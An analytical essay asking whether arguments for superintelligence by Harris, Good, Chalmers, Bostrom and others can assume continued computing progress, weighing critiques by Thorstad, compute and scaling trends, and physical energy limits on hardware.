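# Technological progress as a premise for superintelligence: can continued improvement in computing be assumed?

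## The premise and the arguments that use it

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers have argued since the 1960s that people will eventually build one. Most of their arguments assume that computer hardware and software will keep improving. This report calls that assumption the premise. How strong a claim it is depends on how fast the improvement has to be and how long it has to last.

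The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris stated the premise in a June 2016 TEDSummit talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016), which has since drawn more than six million views. He asked the audience to imagine standing before two doors. Behind one, computer hardware and software stop getting better. Behind the other, people keep improving their machines until the machines are smarter than they are, and from then on the machines improve themselves.

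Harris reasoned that intelligence and automation are so valuable that people will keep improving the technology if they can, so only the destruction of civilisation could stop them permanently. His examples of what could stop progress were a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic and an asteroid impact. He meant a halt that lasts generation after generation, which he called almost by definition the worst thing ever to happen in human history. A war that shut the world's chip factories for fifty years would not be permanent in this sense, because a later generation could reopen them.

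Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, Harris went on, must reject one of three assumptions:

- Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. Brains consist of atoms and manage general intelligence, so other arrangements of atoms could too.
- People will continue to improve their intelligent machines. They want cures for Alzheimer's disease and cancer and a better grasp of economics and the climate, and intelligence is the means to all of these.
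- Humans do not stand at or near the peak of intelligence. The range that runs from a chicken to the mathematician John von Neumann very likely extends much further. Speed alone would carry a machine past us: electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers would get through 20,000 years of their work in a week.

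Only the assumption about continued improvement predicts what people will do. A year earlier, in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, Harris (2015) had stated it more bluntly: "We need only continue to produce better computers." He wrote that we will do so unless we destroy ourselves or meet our end some other way.

Harris's argument has two gaps. First, he said that people will improve their technology if they are able to, but catastrophe is only one way they could lose that ability. Engineers might also run out of improvements that physics permits or that anyone can afford, even if civilisation survives. Second, his list contains only calamities and leaves out a deliberate decision to stop. He dismissed that possibility by comparing progress to a train that has left the station with "no brake to pull", and supported this only by citing the value of intelligence and, later in the talk,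 the race between companies and governments to reach superintelligence first.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Harris borrowed the phrase "intelligence explosion" from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

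Continued progress plays a different role in this reasoning before the first ultraintelligent machine exists than it does afterwards. Before then, human engineers have to supply the progress, and Good's argument does not show that they will. It defines an ultraintelligent machine and works out what would happen if one existed. To fill this gap, Good relied on a forecast that someone would, more probably than not, build the machine within the twentieth century.

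That forecast depended on the supply of equipment as well as on a better understanding of the brain. Good thought the first machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and expected it to be "ultraparallel", with very many parts calculating at once. A few years before, Good (1962) had suggested that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and a small percentage more would pay for "the baby Newton and better". On this view, most of what remains after building the lizard-level machine is paying for more machinery.

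Good's argument assumes continued progress up to the first ultraintelligent machine. After that, the machines make the improvements themselves, and the argument tries to show that progress will continue. It succeeds only if each better designer can find enough further improvements to make. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a long analysis by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins from Good's paragraph and focuses on this condition. It treats the key issue as the return on "cognitive reinvestment": how much additional thinking a system gets from more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and how much larger, faster or better-designed a mind that thinking can then produce. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it would not if these returns were poor enough.

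### Chalmers's version and its escape clause

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out Good's argument in explicit steps so that a critic can see which one to attack. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as capable as an average human, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The three premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, and that if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after. Chalmers qualifies each with "absent defeaters" and stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

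Chalmers calls the claim that there will be AI the equivalence premise, and offers two main reasons for it. The first is that the brain is a machine and people will become able to emulate it, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. The claim that people will gain this ability assumes continued progress. Chalmers supports it by pointing to the growth in our understanding of biological machines and in our ability to simulate them, and he sees no apparent limit to either. The second reason is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Humans have some foresight, so they should be able to do the same much faster, provided they keep working on it.

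The extension premise, the step from AI to AI+, relies most openly on the pattern of progress in the computer industry. New computing products soon become obsolete, and Chalmers expects the same of the first human-level AI. He calls a method of building intelligent systems extendible if people can easily improve the method to build more intelligent ones. Machine learning probably qualifies, since engineers can refine the learning algorithm and extend the training. Brain emulation may not, because beyond a certain point a better emulation still produces the same brain. The premise therefore requires that the first method to reach human level either be extendible or help people find another that is.

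Good's reasoning supports the last step, the amplification premise. Chalmers argues that this premise depends mainly on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He grants that the thesis could fail through diminishing returns, with a 10 per cent gain in one generation yielding 5 per cent in the next and 2.5 per cent in the one after. If the gains kept halving, the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent. Chalmers thinks it more likely that a 10 per cent gain would lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent. His evidence is that the fairly small gap between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. A single comparison between humans is weak support for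 a thesis about machines that nobody had built.

The phrase "absent defeaters" needs care, because it decides which interruptions count against the argument. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers deliberately does not define it as anything that would prevent superintelligence, since the conclusion would then be close to trivial. He divides defeaters into two classes:

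- Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters and shortages of resources. Chalmers could not exclude a global war or a technological accident that ends progress before AI arrives. He also noted that most feedback loops in nature run out of steam for want of something like energy, though he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last through many generations of AI+.
- Motivational defeaters are failures of will. They include disinclination, where people or machines do not care to take the next step, and active prevention by legal, financial or military means.

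Harris saw nothing that would hold progress back. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but he found it far from obvious that there would be any and doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to stop such research, because stopping would raise the chance that a foreign power got there first. This rivalry is a better reason to expect continued progress than the value of intelligence alone, which is equally a reason for caution. But expecting progress to continue on these grounds is a political judgement, and neither Harris nor Chalmers supported it with evidence about how governments have treated other technologies.

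In a footnote, Chalmers concedes that the line between adverse circumstances and a missing capacity is blurry, and that resource shortages could fall on either side. He says this matters little for his purposes, but it matters a good deal for assessing the premise. Suppose data centres face a lasting shortage of electricity. If the shortage is a defeater, Chalmers's argument is unaffected, because it only concerns a world without defeaters. If the shortage shows that people never had the capacity, the equivalence premise is false. Running out of ideas is a clearer case, because it is one of what Chalmers calls structural obstacles, which the exception for defeaters does not cover.

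### Weak, middle and strong forms

These arguments require different amounts of progress, so it helps to distinguish three versions of the premise. The weak version is that improvement, however slow, will not stop for good before machines surpass people. The middle version is that hardware or software will keep improving substantially over the coming decades. The strong version is that improvement will continue at the exponential rates of recent years.

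Harris's argument uses only the weak form. He said outright that the rate of progress does not matter, a claim that has logical problems. Good's paragraph also requires only the weak form for the period before the first ultraintelligent machine, if its date is ignored. With the date, it requires the middle form, because 35 years of slow improvement would not have led from the computers of 1965 to a machine that outthinks every human.

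Chalmers's argument requires different amounts of progress at different steps. Because "before long" means centuries, the equivalence premise could still hold if progress stalled for a generation or two, but not if it stayed very slow for a thousand years. The steps after AI must each happen within decades, so each requires substantial improvement in that time. This is the middle form applied to a later period. Chalmers never needs the strong form. In 2010 he thought that software was the bigger bottleneck and that "hardware extrapolation is not a good guide". He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but put its probability before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

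Arguments that set a date or predict a runaway use the strong form of the premise. Chalmers describes one, the speed explosion, which goes back to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose processor speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and will do so indefinitely. Once human-level machines do the designing, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so within four years speed would pass every finite bound. Chalmers points out that physics forbids this, but he says the process might still continue up to the physical limits. Yudkowsky gave a version of the argument in a 1996 article and, extrapolating from hardware trends, predicted a singularity by 2021. He later marked the article obsolete.

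People still rely on something close to the strong form of the premise, often in passing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience that his talk rested on the idea that the progress he had just described would continue, and asked, "And why wouldn't it?" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). He reasoned that the recent successes share a technology whose performance keeps growing somewhat predictably.

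Different evidence bears on each form. If chips improved for several years at half their usual pace, the strong form would be false, the middle form would probably still hold, and the weak form would be as plausible as before. The weak form is very hard to refute because any pause could turn out to be temporary. It also provides no basis for estimating whether superintelligence is ten or a thousand years away.

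### How to measure progress

Testing the stronger forms of the premise requires numbers, and most of them measure compute, the amount of calculation done or available. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal settings until it performs well on a large body of data, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. All eight billion people alive, each doing one operation per second, would need about two billion years to match that total.

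Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, adjusted for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in FLOP per second per dollar of a chip's price. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI calculation.) The measure includes the purchase price but not the cost of electricity, cooling or buildings, and it uses the chip's theoretical peak speed, which real programs seldom reach.

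Algorithmic efficiency measures progress in software by how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method matches last year's best score with half the FLOP, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. A developer who uses ten times the FLOP of the base year, with methods four times as efficient, has forty times the effective compute. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated that better methods for language models had the same effect as doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months.

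What does more compute buy? Researchers answer with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs that link a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. In a simple version,

error = *E* + *a* / *C*ᵇ

where *C* is the training compute, *E* is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from the data. The exponent *b* is small in practice. Take 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the compute then removes only about 11 per cent of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes roughly a million times the compute. Equal steps of improvement require compute to multiply, again and again, which is why so much of the debate turns on whether exponential growth can last. The formula covers prediction error alone, and what a given drop in error does for a model's abilities is a separate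 question.

### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, contains the figures for a worked example. The compute that developers use to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training runs is climbing by a factor of 3.5 a year. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Compute equals the money spent multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys, so the two growth factors should multiply to give the growth in compute:

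3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

That is close to the observed fivefold growth, for which Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of four to six. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, spending accounts for about 76 per cent of the growth and cheaper performance for the other 24.

The fit is somewhat closer than the data justify. The three rates cover different periods, and the 3.5 has no stated start date. A separate Epoch AI series, which spreads the cost of a computing cluster over the period of training and includes energy, shows spending on large models growing by only 2.4 times a year. Multiplying that by 1.49 gives 3.6, which is below the interval. The chip figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the combined peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the dollars that buyers paid for them. Its 90 per cent interval runs from 36 to 66 per cent a year,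 and the gains arrive in spurts. Company accounts give some support to the higher spending figure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though these totals include much besides training.

Individual models allow a rough check. In the Epoch AI series, OpenAI's GPT-3 of May 2020 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and about $2 million to train. Grok 4, five years later, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and about $500 million. Compute rose about 1,600-fold and cost 250-fold, so each dollar bought about six and a half times as much computation, an improvement of some 44 per cent a year. Two models with heavily rounded costs are weak evidence, but the split between higher spending and more computation per dollar is much the same.

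Spending also accounts for most of the growth in training compute when one counts chips and hours instead of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that each year since 2018, developers used 1.69 times as many chips as the year before, ran them 1.53 times as long, and had chips 1.41 times as fast. More chips and longer runs, both of which cost money, make up nearly three quarters of the growth by this estimate. Epoch AI also attributes most of the increase since 2010, when measured over the whole period at 4.4 times a year, to spending.

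So the strong form of the premise, as it applies to training compute, is mainly a claim about budgets. If spending on training runs levelled off and chips kept improving at their recent pace, training compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months or just over. Under the illustrative scaling law above, the millionfold increase that halves the remaining error would take about 35 years at that slower rate, compared with under nine at the present rate.

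## What follows logically if machines keep improving

Harris told his audience that his conclusion does not require exponential growth or the continuation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. "[A]ny progress is enough to get us into the end zone," he said. Taken literally, this is false, because machines can improve in every generation forever and still never reach a given level if the gains shrink so fast that their total stays below what is needed.

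In the table below, a machine starts at 1 on some scale of ability, and every generation improves on the one before. The first gain is always 10 per cent.

| Successive gains | Level after 10 generations | Level after 100 generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.6 | 13,800 | None |
| 10%, 9.9%, 9.8%, … (each gain 1% smaller than the last) | 2.5 | 460 | About 17,300 |
| 10%, 9%, 8.1%, … (each gain 10% smaller) | 1.9 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
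| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … (each gain half the last) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | 1.67 | None |

Chalmers uses these halving gains to illustrate diminishing returns. If superintelligence stood at 2 on this scale, engineers whose gains kept halving could improve their machines year after year, as they do behind Harris's second door, without ever reaching superintelligence.

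Shrinking gains alone do not determine how far machines can improve, though. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is 1 per cent smaller than the one before, ability still has a ceiling, but it is about 17,000 times the starting level. If each generation's gain is instead 10 per cent divided by the generation number, there is no ceiling, but doubling the machine's ability takes about 620 generations. Multiplying it by ten takes about six billion, which at one generation a year is longer than the Sun is expected to last.

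Harris must therefore also assume either that the gains do not shrink fast enough to have a finite total, or that the ceiling lies above superintelligence. If the gains are a fixed percentage, he is right that the rate affects only the date. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent, which grows exponentially without ever making its owner suddenly rich. Machines that improved by 1 per cent a year would still be a thousand times better after about 700 years.

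Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought humans close to the upper limit of intelligence. In a later reply to critics, he borrowed a remark from one of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who saw little reason to think superintelligence possible but agreed that the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation is unlikely to be the highest level there is.

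These considerations are about what is possible, while the table is about what one series of improvements attains. Designers who make only small changes may reach a point where every small change makes the design worse, even though far better designs exist. Chalmers answers that such dead ends are less likely because intelligence can vary along an enormous number of dimensions, and that designers can spot a promising region of designs some distance away and move straight to it. This is a reasonable judgement, but nobody has mapped the space of possible designs.

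Chalmers also argues that even if no algorithm can be much cleverer than a person, machines could still be faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so this would require hardware powerful enough to run hundreds of minds at about 160 million times human speed.

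### From continued effort to eventual success

Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, offers a more general reason to think that even slow progress will eventually lead to superintelligence. In what he calls the technological completion conjecture, he conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding affects which capabilities come sooner, but general advances in instruments and understanding will eventually make even a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

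The condition assumes a large part of the premise, that effort will continue, but not all of it. A permanent collapse of civilisation would make the condition false, and Bostrom allows that someone could accept the conjecture and still expect efforts to cease. The other part of the premise, that sustained effort will keep producing results, is the conjecture itself. Bostrom names two ways it could fail. A capability might be consistent with physical law but too hard to develop, however long people try. Or people might never develop some technology even though research in general continues, as would happen under a lasting ban on advanced AI.

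The strength of the conjecture depends on what "effectively" means. Suppose that laboratories stay open for ten thousand years and discover nothing useful, although much remains to discover. If their efforts count as having effectively ceased, the conjecture's condition already requires success, and the conjecture is close to trivial. If they don't, the conjecture is a substantial claim and these laboratories are a counterexample to it. Bostrom seems to intend the substantial claim, since he says the conjecture would be false if an indefinitely long effort failed. Even so, the conjecture supports only the weak form of the premise, because it sets no date, and it applies to superintelligence only if superintelligence is possible.

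Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, tried to make the case for an intelligence explosion with fewer assumptions about trends. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), they say that they do not assume Moore's law will continue, or that progress in hardware determines progress in software, or that technological trends are exponential. They look instead for outcomes that many different paths lead to, as evolution has arrived at eyes many times over. They list four factors that could slow progress towards AI:

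- an end to Moore's law
- the depletion of low-hanging fruit, so that each new discovery takes more effort than earlier ones
- a collapse of society, through political, economic, technological or natural disaster
- disinclination, which includes active prevention

Muehlhauser and Salamon do without Moore's law, but they still need the weak form of the premise. The items on their list threaten it in different ways. Collapse and disinclination would end the effort, so Bostrom's condition would no longer hold. Moore's law could end and the easy discoveries could run out even if everyone kept working as hard as before. Muehlhauser and Salamon say the depletion of easy discoveries would slow research, but it might also make gains shrink as they do in the table. If gains shrank fast enough, progress would approach a ceiling without any disaster or decision to stop.

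### The extension premise and the proportionality thesis

This problem affects some steps of Chalmers's argument more than others. The extension premise only has to take machines from human level to just beyond the most intelligent human, and it relies on an extendible method to do so. The standard way to make a human-level intelligence is biological reproduction, which is not obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex would not make our babies geniuses.

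McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that this step needs only a small, finite extension. A ceiling would therefore defeat the extension premise only if it lay almost exactly at human level, either because intelligence goes no higher or because we cannot create anything higher. It would be a strange coincidence for either limit to fall there.

The amplification premise spans a much larger gap, from just above the best human to superintelligence. Chalmers defends it with a sequence of machines that starts with AI₁, the first machine beyond human level, which is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, by δ. Each machine creates the next, which is more intelligent by at least δ. If every machine has such a successor and δ is a fixed ratio, the sequence reaches superintelligence. The proportionality thesis is supposed to guarantee each successor. It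 holds that, within some class of systems, an increase of δ in intelligence brings an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that those systems can design.

McDermott pointed out that ever smaller increases approach a limit. Chalmers answered that the increases in his argument don't keep shrinking, because he defines each step as an increase of at least δ. He is right about the definition, but it doesn't show that a next step exists. Chalmers agreed that the proportionality thesis is the key issue and said he had no knockdown argument for it. He was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

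Machines do not have to keep improving forever to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times human ability, machines that start at human level and improve by 10 per cent each generation reach it in 49 generations. The rate of improvement can also fall slightly. If each gain is 1 per cent smaller than the last, machines pass the hundredfold mark in the 65th generation, but if each gain is 10 per cent smaller than the last, they never reach it.

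A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences, at Berkeley, showed how easily such a thesis can go wrong with a parallel argument for a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. On this reasoning, if we taught someone to surpass every existing teacher, that superteacher would train still better teachers, who would do the same. But a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain probably limits what any teacher can achieve. A defender of Good's argument has to show that designing machines differs from teaching in these respects.

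### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the most detailed critique of the growth assumptions in these arguments. Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will gain intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a model in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks that claims like this start with a low probability, so their defenders need strong evidence, and that rapid growth so far is not enough. For example, in 1960 researchers fitted a curve to the accelerating growth of world population and projected that the population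 would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

His next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are deeper and warier. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Semiconductor research has become less productive too. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

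Falling productivity slows growth, but more research effort can make up for it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how much more is needed. In its model, the level of technology depends on all the research done so far, and better technology allows machines to do more research. If a 1 per cent increase in cumulative research improves technology enough to raise the pace of research by more than 1 per cent, growth keeps accelerating. If the pace rises by exactly 1 per cent, growth settles at a constant rate, and if it rises by less, growth becomes slower than exponential. Even then, the technology level in the model has no ceiling as long as research continues. Such diminishing returns could therefore prevent an intelligence explosion, but they don't contradict the weak form of the premise.

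Bottlenecks are a different kind of obstacle. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole algorithm will never run more than ten times faster. Thorstad notes that better hardware also requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate power, and that nobody will make all of this work thousands of times more efficient overnight.

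A theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggests that slow generations are a bigger obstacle to runaway growth than small gains. When improvement comes in separate generations, ability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if the gains add up to infinity while the generation times add up to a finite total. In one example, generation *n* adds only 1/*n* to ability and takes 1/*n*^1.01 units of time. If the unit is a year, ability becomes infinite in about 101 years. But if every generation takes at least a month, even enormous gains cannot produce a singularity in this strict sense. Infinite ability is impossible anyway, and growth that falls short of it could still be very fast, but larger gains do not reduce the minimum time needed to build a factory.

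Thorstad adds that progress will run into physical constraints, such as the heat from densely packed transistors. His last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and Thorstad asks what notion of intelligence would make that true.

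Given these reasons, he argues that Chalmers and Bostrom have not met their burden of proof. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person covers only the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It also conflates intelligence with skill in design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

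Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* makes the rate of improvement equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. If effort grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence *I* and recalcitrance is constant, the rate is proportional to *I* and growth is ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, which makes the rate proportional to *I*². He supports this assumption with a scenario, roughly in line with Moore's law, in which capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose steeply, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising. This seems right and removes the evidence for Bostrom's assumption, but the assumption could still hold for machines that do their own research.

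### Linear gains and the choice of scale

For the claim that intelligence lags behind hardware, Thorstad relies on Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They measured what additional compute bought in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and found the same pattern in each: performance rose by roughly equal steps each time compute multiplied. A tenfold increase in compute went with gains such as these:

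- 242 more points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, in chess
- 246 more Elo points in Go
- a reduction of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of weather forecasts
- 6.7 more points on a measure of success in predicting how proteins fold

The pattern is good evidence that adding compute alone yields smaller and smaller improvements. Whether it counts against an intelligence explosion depends on the units used to measure improvement. For example, the error of a temperature forecast cannot fall below zero, so the reduction in error, measured in degrees, could not keep growing exponentially however intelligent the forecaster became.

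Elo ratings have no upper limit, but they are logarithmic. A player with a 242-point lead should score about 80 per cent, which is odds of roughly four to one, and each further 242 points multiplies the odds by four. In the chess results, tenfold compute makes a program four times stronger, measured by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. If compute grows exponentially, so does strength by this measure. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential increase, and the odds derived from his own evidence are one. His weaker claim still holds by this measure, since the fourfold gain in strength is smaller than the tenfold increase in compute.

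Chalmers noted in 2010 that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He concluded that the argument is interesting only for measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence well enough. People disagree about which measures do. A post on the forum LessWrong, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, favours the logarithm of effective compute, partly because it corresponds best to IQ. On that scale, a fivefold increase in compute every year appears as linear progress, although the choice of scale doesn't change what the machines can do.

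Whether a machine outranks every human does not depend on the scale used, as long as the scale preserves the order of systems. Harris's argument, once it includes an assumption about the ceiling, concerns only this question. Chess shows that linear gains can close a large gap. At 242 rating points per tenfold increase in compute, a program that starts 1,000 points behind the world champion needs about 14,000 times as much compute to catch up. That takes 27 years if compute doubles every two years, and six if it grows fivefold a year. Chess computers overtook the best humans in the 1990s.

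### What Thorstad denies and what he grants

Thorstad denies that explosive growth would be sustained, but he grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level. He also accepts that the proportionality thesis may have held at some point in the history of AI, and that a new technology such as brain emulation might improve quickly at first. He does not say that an explosion is physically impossible. Someone could accept all five of his reasons and still expect superintelligence to arrive slowly, over one or more centuries. His conclusion would matter most to people who expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly, since a slow approach leaves more time to react.

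Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author reply to Thorstad in *rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version with a mathematical model and evidence on progress in machine learning. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) likewise concludes that, if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

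Much of this reply depends on how research output grows with the number of machine researchers. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that doubling a chatbot's thinking time or training time does not make its results twice as good. Davidson's co-author answered that copies would work on different tasks in parallel, and asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. A laboratory that hires more people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original. The critic replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and doubted that running a chatbot five times would make its ideas five times as good. Both accepted that the first few copies would each add roughly as much as Ava does, but they disagreed about how long that would continue.

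## Theoretical limits on hardware and software

Progress in computing could also run into limits that no amount of engineering can remove. Physics limits how much computation can be done with a joule of energy (the energy a one-watt device uses in a second), and mathematics sets a minimum number of steps for some calculations. If computers were already close to these limits, the middle and strong forms of the premise would be hard to defend.

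### The energy needed to erase a bit

A bit is a physical object with two distinguishable states. To erase it is to force it into one of them, say 0, whatever it held before. Two different pasts then lead to the same present, and the microscopic laws of physics do not merge histories in this way. The lost difference has to survive somewhere else, in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, concluded that erasing one bit releases at least

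*kT* ln 2

of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Comparing this limit with a real chip requires an assumption about how many bits a floating-point operation erases. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) assumes ten for 8-bit numbers. The operation takes in two numbers and returns one, which erases eight bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. By the same reasoning, a 4-bit operation erases about five bits, so a joule could power about 7 × 10¹⁹ such operations at the limit. Based on the speed and power figures in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), Nvidia's Rubin chip, which entered volume production in 2026,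 performs about 2.5 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule at its advertised peak, a factor of nearly three million below the limit.

That number depends on how many bits each operation is assumed to erase. Nearly every logic gate in an ordinary circuit erases information, and if a practical design had to erase 1,000 bits per operation, the gap would shrink to about 14,000-fold. The gap looks far larger when measured by the energy used per token, the fragment of a word that a language model produces in one step. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) measures it this way and puts current AI hardware 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times short of the thermodynamic limit. The logic gates account for a factor of only 10³ to 10⁶. The rest arises because a model does about 10¹² operations to produce a token, and Landauer's principle doesn't determine how many of those operations are necessary.

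### The nearer ceiling for ordinary silicon

Heat alone would randomly flip a switch that held its state with only *kT* ln 2 of energy. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the working minimum for reliable logic at about 100 *kT* per switching event, roughly 140 times Landauer's limit. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so chips that run them could use less energy per event. A whole operation uses more energy than a single switching event because it involves many such events and sends signals along wires.

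Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, added up these costs for CMOS, the technology behind almost all processors. Their model has two terms:

energy per operation = (heat per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The smallest circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has around 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in each operation. That gives a minimum of 30 switching events per multiplication, but control circuitry could raise the number to 3,000. The energy used by wires is harder to reduce. A wire stores charge, which the chip has to supply again each time the signal changes. Shrinking the transistors shortens the wires but does little to reduce their capacitance per centimetre, which has barely changed since 2007. Lowering the voltage would save a lot of energy,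 since energy depends on the square of the voltage, but below about 0.1 volts a practical circuit could no longer reliably distinguish on from off.

Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range and drew thousands of random combinations. Their central estimate for the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Assuming that a 16-bit operation uses sixteen times as much energy as a 4-bit one, this is about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when they wrote. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Chip efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that pace it would reach the central estimate around 2044.

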